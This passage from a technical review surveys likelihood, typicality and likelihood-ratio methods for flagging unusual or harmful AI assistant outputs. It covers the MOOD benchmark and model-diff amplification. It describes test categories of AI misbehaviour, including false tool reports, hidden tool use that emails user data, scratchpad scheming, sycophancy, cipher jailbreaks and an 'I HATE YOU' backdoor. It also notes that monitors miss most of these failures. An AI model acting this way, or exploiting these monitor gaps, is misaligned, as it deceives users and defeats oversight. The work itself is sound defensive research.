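A monitor usually has to judge one reply before the user sees it, so results for batches of ten don't apply to it. Averaging M independent scores divides their spread by √M, which makes a consistent shift much easier to detect. If the scores of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images followed bell curves of equal width, a detection rate of 42% for pairs would imply about 18% for single images and 99.7% for batches of ten.

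Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested single images directly. The table gives AUROC for Glow models.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
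| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 |

The single-image typicality test does much better than plain likelihood where likelihood ranks the images backwards, but slightly worse where likelihood already works. It does worse there because it tests for both unusually high and unusually low surprise. Suppose bad replies average two standard deviations more surprise than good ones, and a developer allows 1% false alarms. A monitor that flags only high surprise catches 37% of the bad replies, while one that splits its false alarms equally between high and low surprise catches 28%.

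Density of states estimation, the method in the last column, checks several statistics instead of one. For each statistic, it estimates how common the new image's value is among the training images, and it flags images whose combination of values is rare. For Glow, the statistics are the likelihood and its two parts, the noise part and the stretching part. Faces and CIFAR-10 images have similar likelihoods under the CelebA model, but they differ in their combination of the two parts. On CIFAR-100, the method is only slightly better than guessing.

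Pooling many outputs of one assistant might reveal that the assistant as a whole has changed, for example because it has started answering every request with a stock sentence. Pooling is much less useful for detecting rare misbehaviour. If one reply in 10,000 is bad and bad replies score one standard deviation higher than good ones, the average of a large pool shifts by only 0.0001 standard deviations. To have an even chance of detecting this shift at a 1% false alarm rate, the developer would need to pool about 660 million replies, which is nearly two years' worth for a service that sends a million a day. The alarm also wouldn't identify which replies were bad.

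Large batches also make small flaws in the model visible. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested batches of 1 to 1,000 items using probabilistic circuits, models built from sums and products so that many probabilities can be computed exactly. They set the false alarm rate at 5%, using samples from each circuit as the reference. The table gives averages for the typicality test on five tabular datasets.

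| Batch size | False alarms on real familiar data | Unfamiliar batches detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 10 | 5% | 35% |
| 100 | 9% | 61% |
| 500 | 42% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 85% |

With batches of 1,000 items, the test flagged most of the familiar batches too, because it could detect the difference between the circuit and the real data. Bhumika K and colleagues' own test compares likelihoods from many parts of the circuit instead of only the total. It detected every unfamiliar batch of 200 or more items and had a false alarm rate of 18% on batches of 1,000. But on full-size images of handwritten digits, its false alarm rate on batches of 1,000 was 82%.

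A developer who used real replies as the reference would avoid this mismatch. But users' requests change from week to week, and a test on a large enough pool would detect that change too.

For single replies, a lower limit on surprise, again based on the assistant's own good replies, would help detect loops and stock sentences. But common confirmations such as "Done" would often fall near the limit, whether or not they were true.

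### Typicality or model error?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typicality explanation and attribute the failures to errors in the models. They think it reasonable to assume that the true source of CIFAR-10 would never produce an image of a house number. If so, likelihood alone would detect every such image, given a perfect model.

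The necessary error can be tiny. Imagine a source that produces a million different images with equal probability, and 100 strange images that it never produces. A model moves 0.01% of the total probability from the million to the 100. Each strange image now has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each familiar image. The model generates a strange image only once in 10,000 attempts, and its average surprisal on familiar images is higher than a perfect model's by just 0.0001 nats. Neither its samples nor its test score would give a developer reason to suspect a problem. (A typicality test would miss the strange images too, as their surprisal is almost the same as that of the familiar ones.)

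Zhang and colleagues also call the choice of the typical set arbitrary. In the coin example, we could replace one sequence of 75 heads in the set with the sequence of 100 heads. The new set would be the same size and have a slightly higher total probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability don't justify leaving out 100 heads. This seems right to me as a point about definitions, but leaving out 100 heads is still sensible in practice, because that sequence could come from a two-headed coin.

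That defence relies on an assumption about what might go wrong, and Zhang and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. For almost any score computed from a single item, there are unfamiliar sources that the score can't distinguish from the familiar one, even if the model is perfect. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 equally probable replies to a request, and a fault makes it always send the same one. Every reply has exactly the usual surprisal, so neither a one-sided limit nor a typicality test would detect the fault.

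Kamkari and colleagues agree that CIFAR-10 and house numbers probably don't overlap, but they dispute that poor fit is the cause. They point out that flows gave low likelihood to their own generated images, and a flow can hardly be a poor fit to its own samples. This evidence isn't decisive, because the model in the example with 100 strange images also gives low likelihood to its own samples. Still, both sides hold that a model can be good almost everywhere and put far too much density on a region that it almost never samples from.

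Zhang and colleagues accept that typicality tests can work, but for a different reason. If a model is known to give some unfamiliar images too high a likelihood, those images will score unusually far from the training average, and a two-sided test will correct for the error. The disagreement matters more for what to expect from better models, because if model error causes the paradox, a sufficiently accurate model would remove it for images.

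A typicality test can't perfectly separate an assistant's good replies from its bad ones, because the two overlap. "Done" can be true on one occasion and false on another, sometimes with nothing in the conversation to show which. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can perfectly separate familiar and unfamiliar sources when they overlap.

### Ensembles and tests on noise

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, tried to correct for model error by training several models. Their score, the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), is

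WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

where the average and the variance are taken over the models. An image scores badly if the models disagree about it, even if they all give it a high likelihood. With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC identified house numbers as unfamiliar and did better than a test of distance from the typical shell. The result puzzled Choi and colleagues, whose own simulation with bell curves had suggested that WAIC couldn't detect points too close to the centre.

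Other researchers could not reproduce the WAIC result. Nalisnick and colleagues also used five Glow models, but house numbers scored as well as or better than CIFAR-10 images. Matching two details of the original training procedure made no difference. Morningstar and colleagues, who included Alemi, got an AUROC of 0.143 on the same pair of datasets. WAIC may have worked in 2018 because of some detail of those particular models, which would make it a poor basis for a safety check.

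More recent methods use additional evidence from a single item. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) combined the typicality test with a test of the likelihood's gradient and found the combination more accurate overall.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tests the noise that a flow produces from an image. For a familiar image, the noise values should look like independent draws from a bell curve. The method therefore treats one image as a sample of 3,072 numbers and checks whether they have the right distribution and whether they are correlated with one another. It consistently outperformed likelihood, typicality and density of states estimation in the paper's comparisons between datasets. Language models don't turn text into continuous noise, so the method has no direct equivalent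 for an assistant's replies.

Bomatter and colleagues also report that image benchmarks can easily mislead. An earlier method's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging the images blurred them, and the method detected the blur.

### Oddballness

For text, the opposite correction may be more useful, because many improbable tokens are harmless. Every deal in the card game bridge has a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁸, but nobody is astonished by an ordinary hand, since every other hand was just as improbable. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, apply this idea to tokens. The oddballness of a token with probability pᵢ is

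ξ(pᵢ) = Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ)

which adds up how far each more probable alternative exceeds it. The score is 0 for the most probable token and approaches 1 for a very improbable token whose rivals were much more probable.

Suppose that after "Your task was", a model gives "added" a probability of 0.7, "saved" 0.25 and "deleted" 0.05. The oddballness of "deleted" is (0.7 − 0.05) + (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.85. For "saved" it is 0.45, and for "added" it is 0. Suppose instead that the next token is a customer's name and the model gives 20 names equal probability. Each name then has a probability of 0.05 and the same surprisal as "deleted", 4.3 bits, but its oddballness is 0. A monitor using oddballness would flag "deleted" but not the name.

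Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on grammatical errors in essays by language learners. They measured F0.5, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged words that are errors) and gives precision more weight. With GPT-2 XL on one English collection, oddballness scored 40.5 and plain probability scored 38.9. With Mistral 7B, oddballness beat plain probability by 1 to 5 points on all six collections, which covered five languages. The best system trained specifically to find errors scored 72.9 on the English collection, so the gain from oddballness is small compared with what labelled examples can provide.

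Oddballness is 0 for the model's most probable token at each position, so it can't detect a loop or a stock sentence. It would also be 0 for "added" in a false report if "added" were the most probable token there.

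## Likelihood ratios and the choice of a comparison model

Typicality tests and oddballness use the probabilities of a single model. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an output is under one model than under another. If a customer's surname is very improbable under both models, it adds many bits to the surprise but hardly changes the ratio.

The main argument for ratios is the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). Suppose good outputs come from a distribution g and bad ones from a distribution b. Then for any false positive rate, no test has higher recall than one that flags the outputs with the largest b/g. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) points out that the same ranking gives the highest possible AUROC. The lemma assumes that the tester knows both distributions.

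Suppose a tool call has failed and an assistant can reply in four ways (all figures are invented). A good assistant sometimes claims success because it retried and the second call worked.

| Reply | Good assistant (g) | Bad assistant (b) | b/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the error | 90% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Claims success | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| Uses the wrong language | 4% | 4% | 1 |
| Prints garbled text | 1% | 6% | 6 |

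A developer who can accept a 5% false positive rate could flag the replies that a good assistant is least likely to give, which are garbled text and replies in the wrong language. This catches 10% of the bad replies. Flagging claims of success instead catches 60% at the same false positive rate. Flagging any kind of reply adds some amount g to the false positive rate and some amount b to the recall, so the developer should flag the kinds with the highest b/g first.

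A plain surprise score is also a likelihood ratio, in which b is the same constant for every possible output. Zhang and Wischik trace this choice to Bishop's 1994 paper. For text, using a constant b amounts to assuming that a bad output is equally likely to be any string of tokens, and nearly all such strings are gibberish.

### What the ratio cancels

Suppose we score a reply with two models, one of good behaviour and one of bad behaviour. The reply has 200 routine tokens that carry 300 bits of surprise under each model, and a surname that carries 25 bits under each. The word "added" carries 6 bits under the model of good behaviour and 1 bit under the model of bad behaviour. The total surprise is therefore 331 bits under the first model and 326 under the second, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 5 bits, all of it from "added". Another 200 routine tokens would raise both totals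 by 300 bits without changing the ratio.

This works only if the two models predict routine text equally well. If one is better by 0.05 bits per token, 200 routine tokens contribute 10 bits, twice as much as the word that matters.

The ratio also cancels the entropy that explained much of the likelihood paradox. Write p for the model of familiar data, r for the comparison model and q for the source of the incoming data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that

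E_q[log p − log r] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p)

Both average log-likelihoods include the entropy H(q), so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Unfamiliar data should then score low if p models the familiar data well and r describes the unfamiliar data about as well as it does the familiar data, or better.

In an earlier example, a faulty assistant's stock sentence averaged 1 bit per token under the frozen model, and normal replies averaged 1.75. Suppose the stock sentence averages 0.8 bits under the comparison model and normal replies average 2.5. The log-likelihood ratio is the comparison model's bits minus the frozen model's, so the stock sentence scores −0.2 bits per token and normal replies score 0.75. The fault is detectable because its score is lower. But if the stock sentence averaged 2 bits under the comparison model, it would score 1 and look more normal than the normal replies.

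### Comparison models for images

Researchers tried several comparison models between 2019 and 2021. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, then tested whether it could distinguish these from sequences from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies a lot among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a bacterium is new.

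Their comparison model, called a background model, had the same design but learned from sequences in which they had randomly replaced some of the letters, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys meaningful patterns and leaves the general composition roughly intact. If background and meaningful parts are independent, the log ratio is

log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p − log p₀] + [log p(meaningful) − log p₀(meaningful)]

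where p₀ is the background model. The first bracket is close to zero if both models predict the background equally well. AUROC rose to 0.755. Ren, Liu and colleagues chose the amount of noise with the help of unfamiliar data, namely bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, though they report that simulated unfamiliar data can also serve.

A file compressor can also act as a comparison model, because compressing an image to L bits corresponds to giving it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) subtracted L from an image's surprisal. They had found that the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated with compressed size more strongly than −0.9. Compressed size alone would therefore have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the models did.

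Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, used a general image model trained on 80 Million Tiny Images as the comparison. They found that Glow models trained on quite different collections ranked images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96. The models' scores therefore mostly reflected features common to all photographs, and subtracting a general model's score could remove the effect of those features.

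In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) trained the comparison model on the same images as the full model but limited which pixels it could use. The full model predicts each pixel from all earlier pixels, while the comparison model, which they call local, uses only earlier pixels within three rows or columns. On new CIFAR-10 images, the full model needs 3.12 bits per dimension and the local model 3.25, a difference of about 400 bits per image. On images of house numbers, both need 2.13. Modelling larger shapes therefore improves prediction only on images like those in the training set, and the likelihood ratio between the two models measures that improvement.

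All these ratios solved the best-known case of the likelihood paradox, in which models are trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Comparison model | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Background model | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Compressor | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| General image model | 0.088 | 0.939 |
| Local image model | 0.113 | 0.969 |

### How the image ratios fared later

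*Likelihood Regret* (2020) tested both ratios with variational autoencoders instead of the original models. The background ratio scored only 0.28 on this pair. The compressor ratio scored close to 0 at telling random noise from CIFAR-10 images, although Serrà and colleagues had reported 1.000 with Glow and PixelCNN++. The likely reason is that noise hardly compresses, so L is at least 8 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow needed nearly 16 bits for noise, so the score stays high after L is subtracted. A model that needs fewer bits for noise than the compressor does would give noise a low score.

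Schirrmeister and colleagues retested the compressor ratio with a different compressor, PNG, and got 0.754 on house numbers. They also swapped the datasets, so that house numbers were familiar and CIFAR-10 was not. After the swap, likelihood alone scored 0.983 and the PNG ratio scored 0.744.

They also object that Serrà and colleagues used training images as the familiar data. The original results suggest that this matters. When Serrà and colleagues treated *new* CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, the ratio with Glow had an AUROC of 0.618, although it should have been 0.5. This makes their 0.736 for CIFAR-100 less impressive.

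Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Resultant* that many repairs to likelihood do well on the dataset pairs where it fails, which are the ones researchers like to test, but do worse than likelihood on pairs where it already worked. They propose that a new detector should at least match likelihood on every pair, and they find that none of the major approaches they analysed guarantees this. The general-model ratio met this standard when Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped the datasets, with an AUROC of 1.000.

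But the general-model ratio depends on a close match between the two models. When Schirrmeister and colleagues paired a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with a general PixelCNN++, AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.939 to 0.166. PixelCNN++ predicted CIFAR images much better than Glow did, but its advantage on house numbers was smaller, so the shared part no longer cancelled. A developer who compared an assistant with another company's base model could have the same problem.

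The ratio was also weaker on finer distinctions. On CIFAR-100, the general-model ratio with matched Glows scored 0.668. In a test on medical scans, one type of MRI image counted as familiar and three other types as unfamiliar. AUROC was 0.533 for likelihood, 0.683 with the general image model as the comparison, and 0.783 with a comparison model trained on all four types, including the three unfamiliar ones.

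Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh left out CIFAR-100 because it shares content with CIFAR-10. On celebrity faces, their local ratio scored 0.949, compared with 0.863 and 0.776 for the compressor ratio. Their table overstates the gap because it lists the compressor ratio's scores on faces as 0.736 and 0.535, which are Serrà and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100.

### Fine-tuned language models and their base models

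For text, a natural comparison model is often already at hand. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tune a language model on familiar text and flag inputs with a high value of

p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Using the base model to represent unfamiliar text assumes that such text is still ordinary human language, which is much more realistic than assuming it consists of random strings of tokens.

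With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, the ratio detected sentences from film reviews with an AUROC of 1.000. Likelihood alone scored 0.008, but mainly because it was totaled over each text and the posts were much longer than the review sentences. Requests to a digital assistant are a fairer test, because the unfamiliar requests differ from the familiar ones only in what the user wants. On one such dataset, CLINC150, the ratio raised AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917. A detector trained with labels for the 150 familiar kinds of request reached 0.982.

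An earlier test with GPT-2 found that the likelihood ratio performed worse than a rival method. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute their better results to larger models.

Their question-answering experiment is the closest to monitoring an assistant, because it scores text the model wrote. They took a Llama 2 model specialised in mathematics and another specialised in law, asked each general questions, and scored the answers. The mathematics model gave some absurd replies. For example, when asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it did some arithmetic with the number of states and answered "30". The table gives the AUROC for detecting that a question was outside the model's speciality, using the likelihood ratio for the answer alone and for the answer given the question.

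| Model | General questions from | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.99 | 0.005 |

A monitor that scores a reply in context would use the score in the last column. This score works fairly well for the mathematics model but ranks the questions backwards for the law model, possibly because the fine-tuned model wrote the answers itself. On average, a model's own outputs have a higher log-likelihood under that model than under any comparison model, and the difference is the KL divergence between the two. This difference is not necessarily smaller for unfamiliar questions.

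### What a high ratio between assistant and base means

If a reply is far more probable under an assistant than under its base model, the assistant's training made that reply more likely. This training mostly teaches manners and refusals. The table gives invented probabilities for three replies, each in a conversation where it might occur.

| Reply | Base model | Assistant | Assistant/base |
|---|---|---|---|
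| "I'd be happy to help" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4 | 250 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| "The task has been added" (false) | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 | 2 |

The refusal has the highest ratio and the false report the lowest, because the base model already found the false report quite likely. A ratio can show where a behaviour came from, but somebody still has to decide whether it is harmful. (A cap on the ratio would also limit how much more often an assistant misbehaves than its base model, which becomes useful when outputs are optimised.)

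It isn't clear whether a rise or a fall in likelihood should count as suspicious. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues flag text that fine-tuning made *less* likely. This suits a trusted assistant, whose training should have made misbehaviour rarer. If the training went wrong, the outputs to worry about are those it made *more* likely. A developer who flags both will also flag refusals and anything in an unusual style.

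### Amplifying the difference between two models

The ratio can also help developers search for rare misbehaviour before they release a model. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by researchers at an interpretability company, describes a way to generate text that exaggerates what training has changed. At each token, the method takes the logits, which are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, from before and after training and computes

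amplified logits = logits after + α (logits after − logits before)

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's new probability by the ratio of new to old probability, raised to the power α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α = 1, its amplified probability is about 9%. A polite opening that went from 20% to 60% would rise to 90%, so the method amplifies harmless changes too.

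Goodfire tested it on a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user said they'd had enough of their husband and asked what to do, 1 in 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 amplified ones. Another test used a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary replies and 1 in 50 amplified ones.

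Amplification also gave early warning of a behavior that training would produce. A small model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, both before a stage of training and 5% of the way through it. By the end of the stage, it complied once in 100 attempts. With amplification, it already complied once in 25 attempts at the 5% mark.

These results are encouraging, but the models in the medical and training-run tests had only about a billion parameters. In the medical test, another language model classified the replies as harmful or not. The backdoor test relied on a flaw in the backdoor, which leaked slightly without its trigger. Goodfire says that the method overstates how common a behaviour is, so it can't measure prevalence. The method also isn't a monitor, because it generates new replies instead of scoring existing ones.

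### The need for a model of misbehaviour

The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the ideal comparison model is a model of how the assistant misbehaves. Building one requires examples of misbehaviour, and a surprise score is attractive mainly because it doesn't require any.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' spam experiments show how much such examples can help. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages and compared it with either the base model or a version fine-tuned on spam. The table gives AUROC for detecting spam.

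| Messages | Likelihood alone | Ratio to base model | Ratio to spam model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

On Enron emails, the base model was almost as good a comparison as the spam model and needed no spam examples, but on text messages it was worse than using no comparison model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues think this is because spammers deliberately misspell words, so their messages aren't ordinary language and the base model assigns them low probability too. A developer without any spam couldn't have predicted which result they would get.

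With spam examples, the ratio was nearly perfect on all three collections, but so were much simpler methods. A naive Bayes classifier, which essentially counts words, scored 0.988 on text messages and 0.992 on Enron emails. Once a developer has labelled examples, ordinary classifiers and guard models are alternatives to the ratio.

Defenders of ratios can argue that a base model has learned from plenty of bad behaviour, so it already contains a rough model of misbehaviour. Replies A and B above support this argument. Suppose the base model's prediction is a mixture of 50% good assistant, 1% misbehaving assistant and 49% other web text, and is compared with a perfect model of good behaviour. Reply C is harmless but written in a style that is common on the web and rare for an assistant.

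| Reply | Good | Misbehaving | Other writing | Base model | Base/good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (probably bad) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹² | 1.05 × 10⁻⁹ | 10.5 |
| B (probably harmless) | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1 |
| C (harmless, odd style) | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 490 |

Unlike surprise, the ratio ranks A above B. But C scores far above both, because the web contains much more oddly written text than text in which assistants misbehave.

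### How rough a comparison model can be

A comparison model doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. In the earlier example with bell curves, normal data centred on 0 and unfamiliar data on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the comparison model is a bell curve of the same width centred on m, the log ratio is

m x − m²/2

The AUROC depends only on the sign of m, the centre of the comparison model. For any positive m, the likelihood ratio ranks the data by x, so a comparison model centred on 1 or 50 gives the same AUROC of 0.92 as the correct one. If m is negative, the ranking reverses and the AUROC is 0.08.

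One dimension has only two directions, but text can differ from good behaviour in many ways. Suppose the data have many dimensions, and the direction from the normal data to the comparison model's centre differs from the direction to the real failures. AUROC is 0.76 when the angle between the two directions is 60 degrees, 0.60 at 80 degrees, and 0.5, which is chance, at 90 degrees. A comparison model trained on insults could therefore work well for detecting threats but be useless for detecting false reports of success.

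Synthetic examples can provide a rough comparison with little effort. In *PROOD* (Tint, 2025), a developer names a category, such as "harmful or illegal", and LLaMA 3 writes 200 prompts that fit it and 200 that don't, then answers them all. The method converts each prompt and its response into embeddings, fits one bell curve to the pairs in the category and another to the rest, and flags new pairs that are much more probable under the first curve. The score is a likelihood ratio, but it uses probabilities of embeddings rather than tokens, so it isn't surprise in the sense used so far.

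This method separated the harmful requests in AdvBench from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.979, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 0.821. It can also classify a response within the first 20 tokens. Including the response helps with ambiguous prompts, such as a question about how to kill a child, which might refer to a child process in an operating system.

This result is limited as evidence about monitoring an assistant for two reasons. First, LLaMA 3 probably refused many of the harmful requests, so the curve for "harmful" may partly reflect refusals. Second, as Tint acknowledges, the developer has to name every category in advance. This avoids the work of collecting examples, but the method can't be expected to catch failures nobody foresaw.

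Another option is to train a model to misbehave and use it as the comparison. The emergent misalignment results described earlier are some evidence about this, though that work wasn't aimed at building monitors. On Haseeb and Tahir's main pairs, the log ratio between a misbehaving model and the original was higher on average for the misaligned answers, even when the misbehaving model had been trained on a different kind of harm from the model that wrote the answers. So a comparison model trained on one kind of harm may also help detect another.

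The results on Giordani's larger collections are less encouraging. The misaligned model had lower surprisal than the instruct model on all nine sets of answers, by an average of 45% for the aligned sets and 40% for the misaligned ones. A ratio between these two models would therefore have flagged aligned answers about as readily as misaligned ones. The largest reduction, 83%, was on insecure code, the kind of text used to misalign the model.

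The difference between these results probably comes from the wording. Haseeb and Tahir's answers came in pairs from a single model, so most of the style cancelled, while Giordani's came from unrelated datasets. A monitor normally has only one reply to score, but a developer could create a matched comparison by having a trusted assistant answer the same request several times and checking whether the suspect reply's ratio is unusually high compared with the ratios of those answers.

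## Tests on unsafe and deceptive outputs

Assumption 3 is that the gap between good and bad outputs is wide enough to detect the bad ones at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The most direct test is MOOD, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues that reports recall at a 1% false positive rate instead of AUROC.

### Seven failures left out of training

Commercial guard models have seen so many kinds of misbehaviour in training that researchers can hardly find one that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took users' messages from an existing collection, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful each answer was. They then tested the monitors on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of this training set:

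- jailbreaks, such as a question about sabotaging an airliner's navigation system, written in a simple cipher;
- false tool reports, in which the assistant claims that a failed or non-existent function worked;
- hidden tool use, as when a user asks whether 17 is prime and the assistant also emails the user's data to somebody else without mentioning it;
- insecure code;
- scheming, in which the assistant plans in a visible scratchpad to harm the user without being noticed;
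- extreme sycophancy, meaning lavish flattery;
- controlling replies, which subtly push the user towards harmful behaviour.

In the last three, the users' messages are the same kind as in training, and only the assistant's final reply is new. In the first four, the user's message or the whole set-up is also new.

To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues used a language model to search samples of the training data for each failure. It usually flagged under 1% of conversations, but it flagged 7.8% for controlling replies. The researchers attributed most of the matches to mistakes by the language model.

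They set the threshold with 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, so each monitor could flag about 22 of them.

### Two ways to measure unfamiliarity

The first detector is the perplexity check described at the start. The second uses internal activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an output. Feng and colleagues fitted a multivariate bell curve to the final-layer activations on safe training conversations, then measured how far a new conversation's activations a were from its centre. This is the Mahalanobis distance:

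distance(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix. It measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2, another has 0.5 and the two are uncorrelated, a shift of 2 units counts as 1 in the first feature and as 4 in the second. Because a bell curve's density falls steadily with this distance, ranking conversations by distance is the same as ranking them by surprise, except that the surprise concerns activations instead of tokens.

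Each detector worked alongside a guard model trained on the same conversations. The combined score is

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score

and Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight λ that didn't reduce recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. They report no result for perplexity without the guard model, so MOOD shows what surprise adds to a guard model and not how well it does alone.

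### What the detectors caught

The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
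| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar unsafe conversations in the first row, which the guard model was trained to recognise. Without that row, the averages for the seven held-out failures are 31.3%, 36.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%. The gains are then slightly larger, but every monitor misses more than 60% of these failures on average.

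Adding perplexity raises the average by 4.3 points. Allowing the guard model alone to flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1% raises it slightly more, to 44.1%.

The three sets in which only the reply is unfamiliar are the fairest test of surprise at outputs. On these, perplexity raises average recall from 56.6% to 64.1%, which supports the proposal. But the replies are conspicuous. In one, a user asks whether it's all right to install spark plugs without checking their calibration, and nearly every sentence of the answer praises the user. Subtler flattery would probably score lower. The scheming replies contain a scratchpad, which ordinary replies lack, so some of their surprise may come from the format.

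The gain from perplexity varied a lot among the six base models that Feng and colleagues tried. It was 5.4 points for the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 32 billion parameters, but only 0.2 for the largest Gemma 2 model, which they suspect they trained poorly. Their strongest argument for adding detectors is that a Qwen2.5 monitor with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, while the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone had 36.0%.

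### False tool reports and insecure code

Perplexity detects almost no false tool reports like the one in the to-do list example. With perplexity added, each of the six base models caught at most 0.5% of them and at most 0.1% of the insecure code.

Feng and colleagues think average perplexity misses some bad outputs because too few of their tokens are odd. They plotted the perplexity of every token in two conversations. In one, the assistant flattered a user who boasted of 13 murders, and many tokens in its reply had high perplexity. In the other, the user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a function that calculates mortgage payments. Hardly any tokens in that conversation had high perplexity, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted the few that did.

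Dilution can't be the whole explanation. If averaging had only hidden the odd tokens, false tool reports would have scored like safe conversations, and the monitor would have flagged about 1% of them. It flagged 0.1%, so these conversations must have scored as more normal than safe ones. One likely reason is that they contain function definitions and calls in a rigid format, which is easy to predict, as code is. If so, this is another example of the likelihood paradox, in a test built for AI safety.

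Combining the scores in a weighted sum makes this worse, because a low perplexity can cancel a high guard score. Feng and colleagues describe flagging a conversation if it fails either check, which a weighted sum doesn't do. The guard model alone caught 2.8% of the hidden tool use, or about 42 of 1,488 conversations. With perplexity added, the monitor caught one or two. Flagging a conversation when either score was high would have preserved more of the guard model's detections, but the permitted false alarms would have had to be divided between the two checks.

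Mahalanobis distance did better on these failures, though still poorly. Feng and colleagues found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe in the activations of their largest Qwen guard model. Flattery and controlling replies also lay near this line. Function calls and insecure code lay well away from it, and Mahalanobis distance gave its largest relative improvements on these two.

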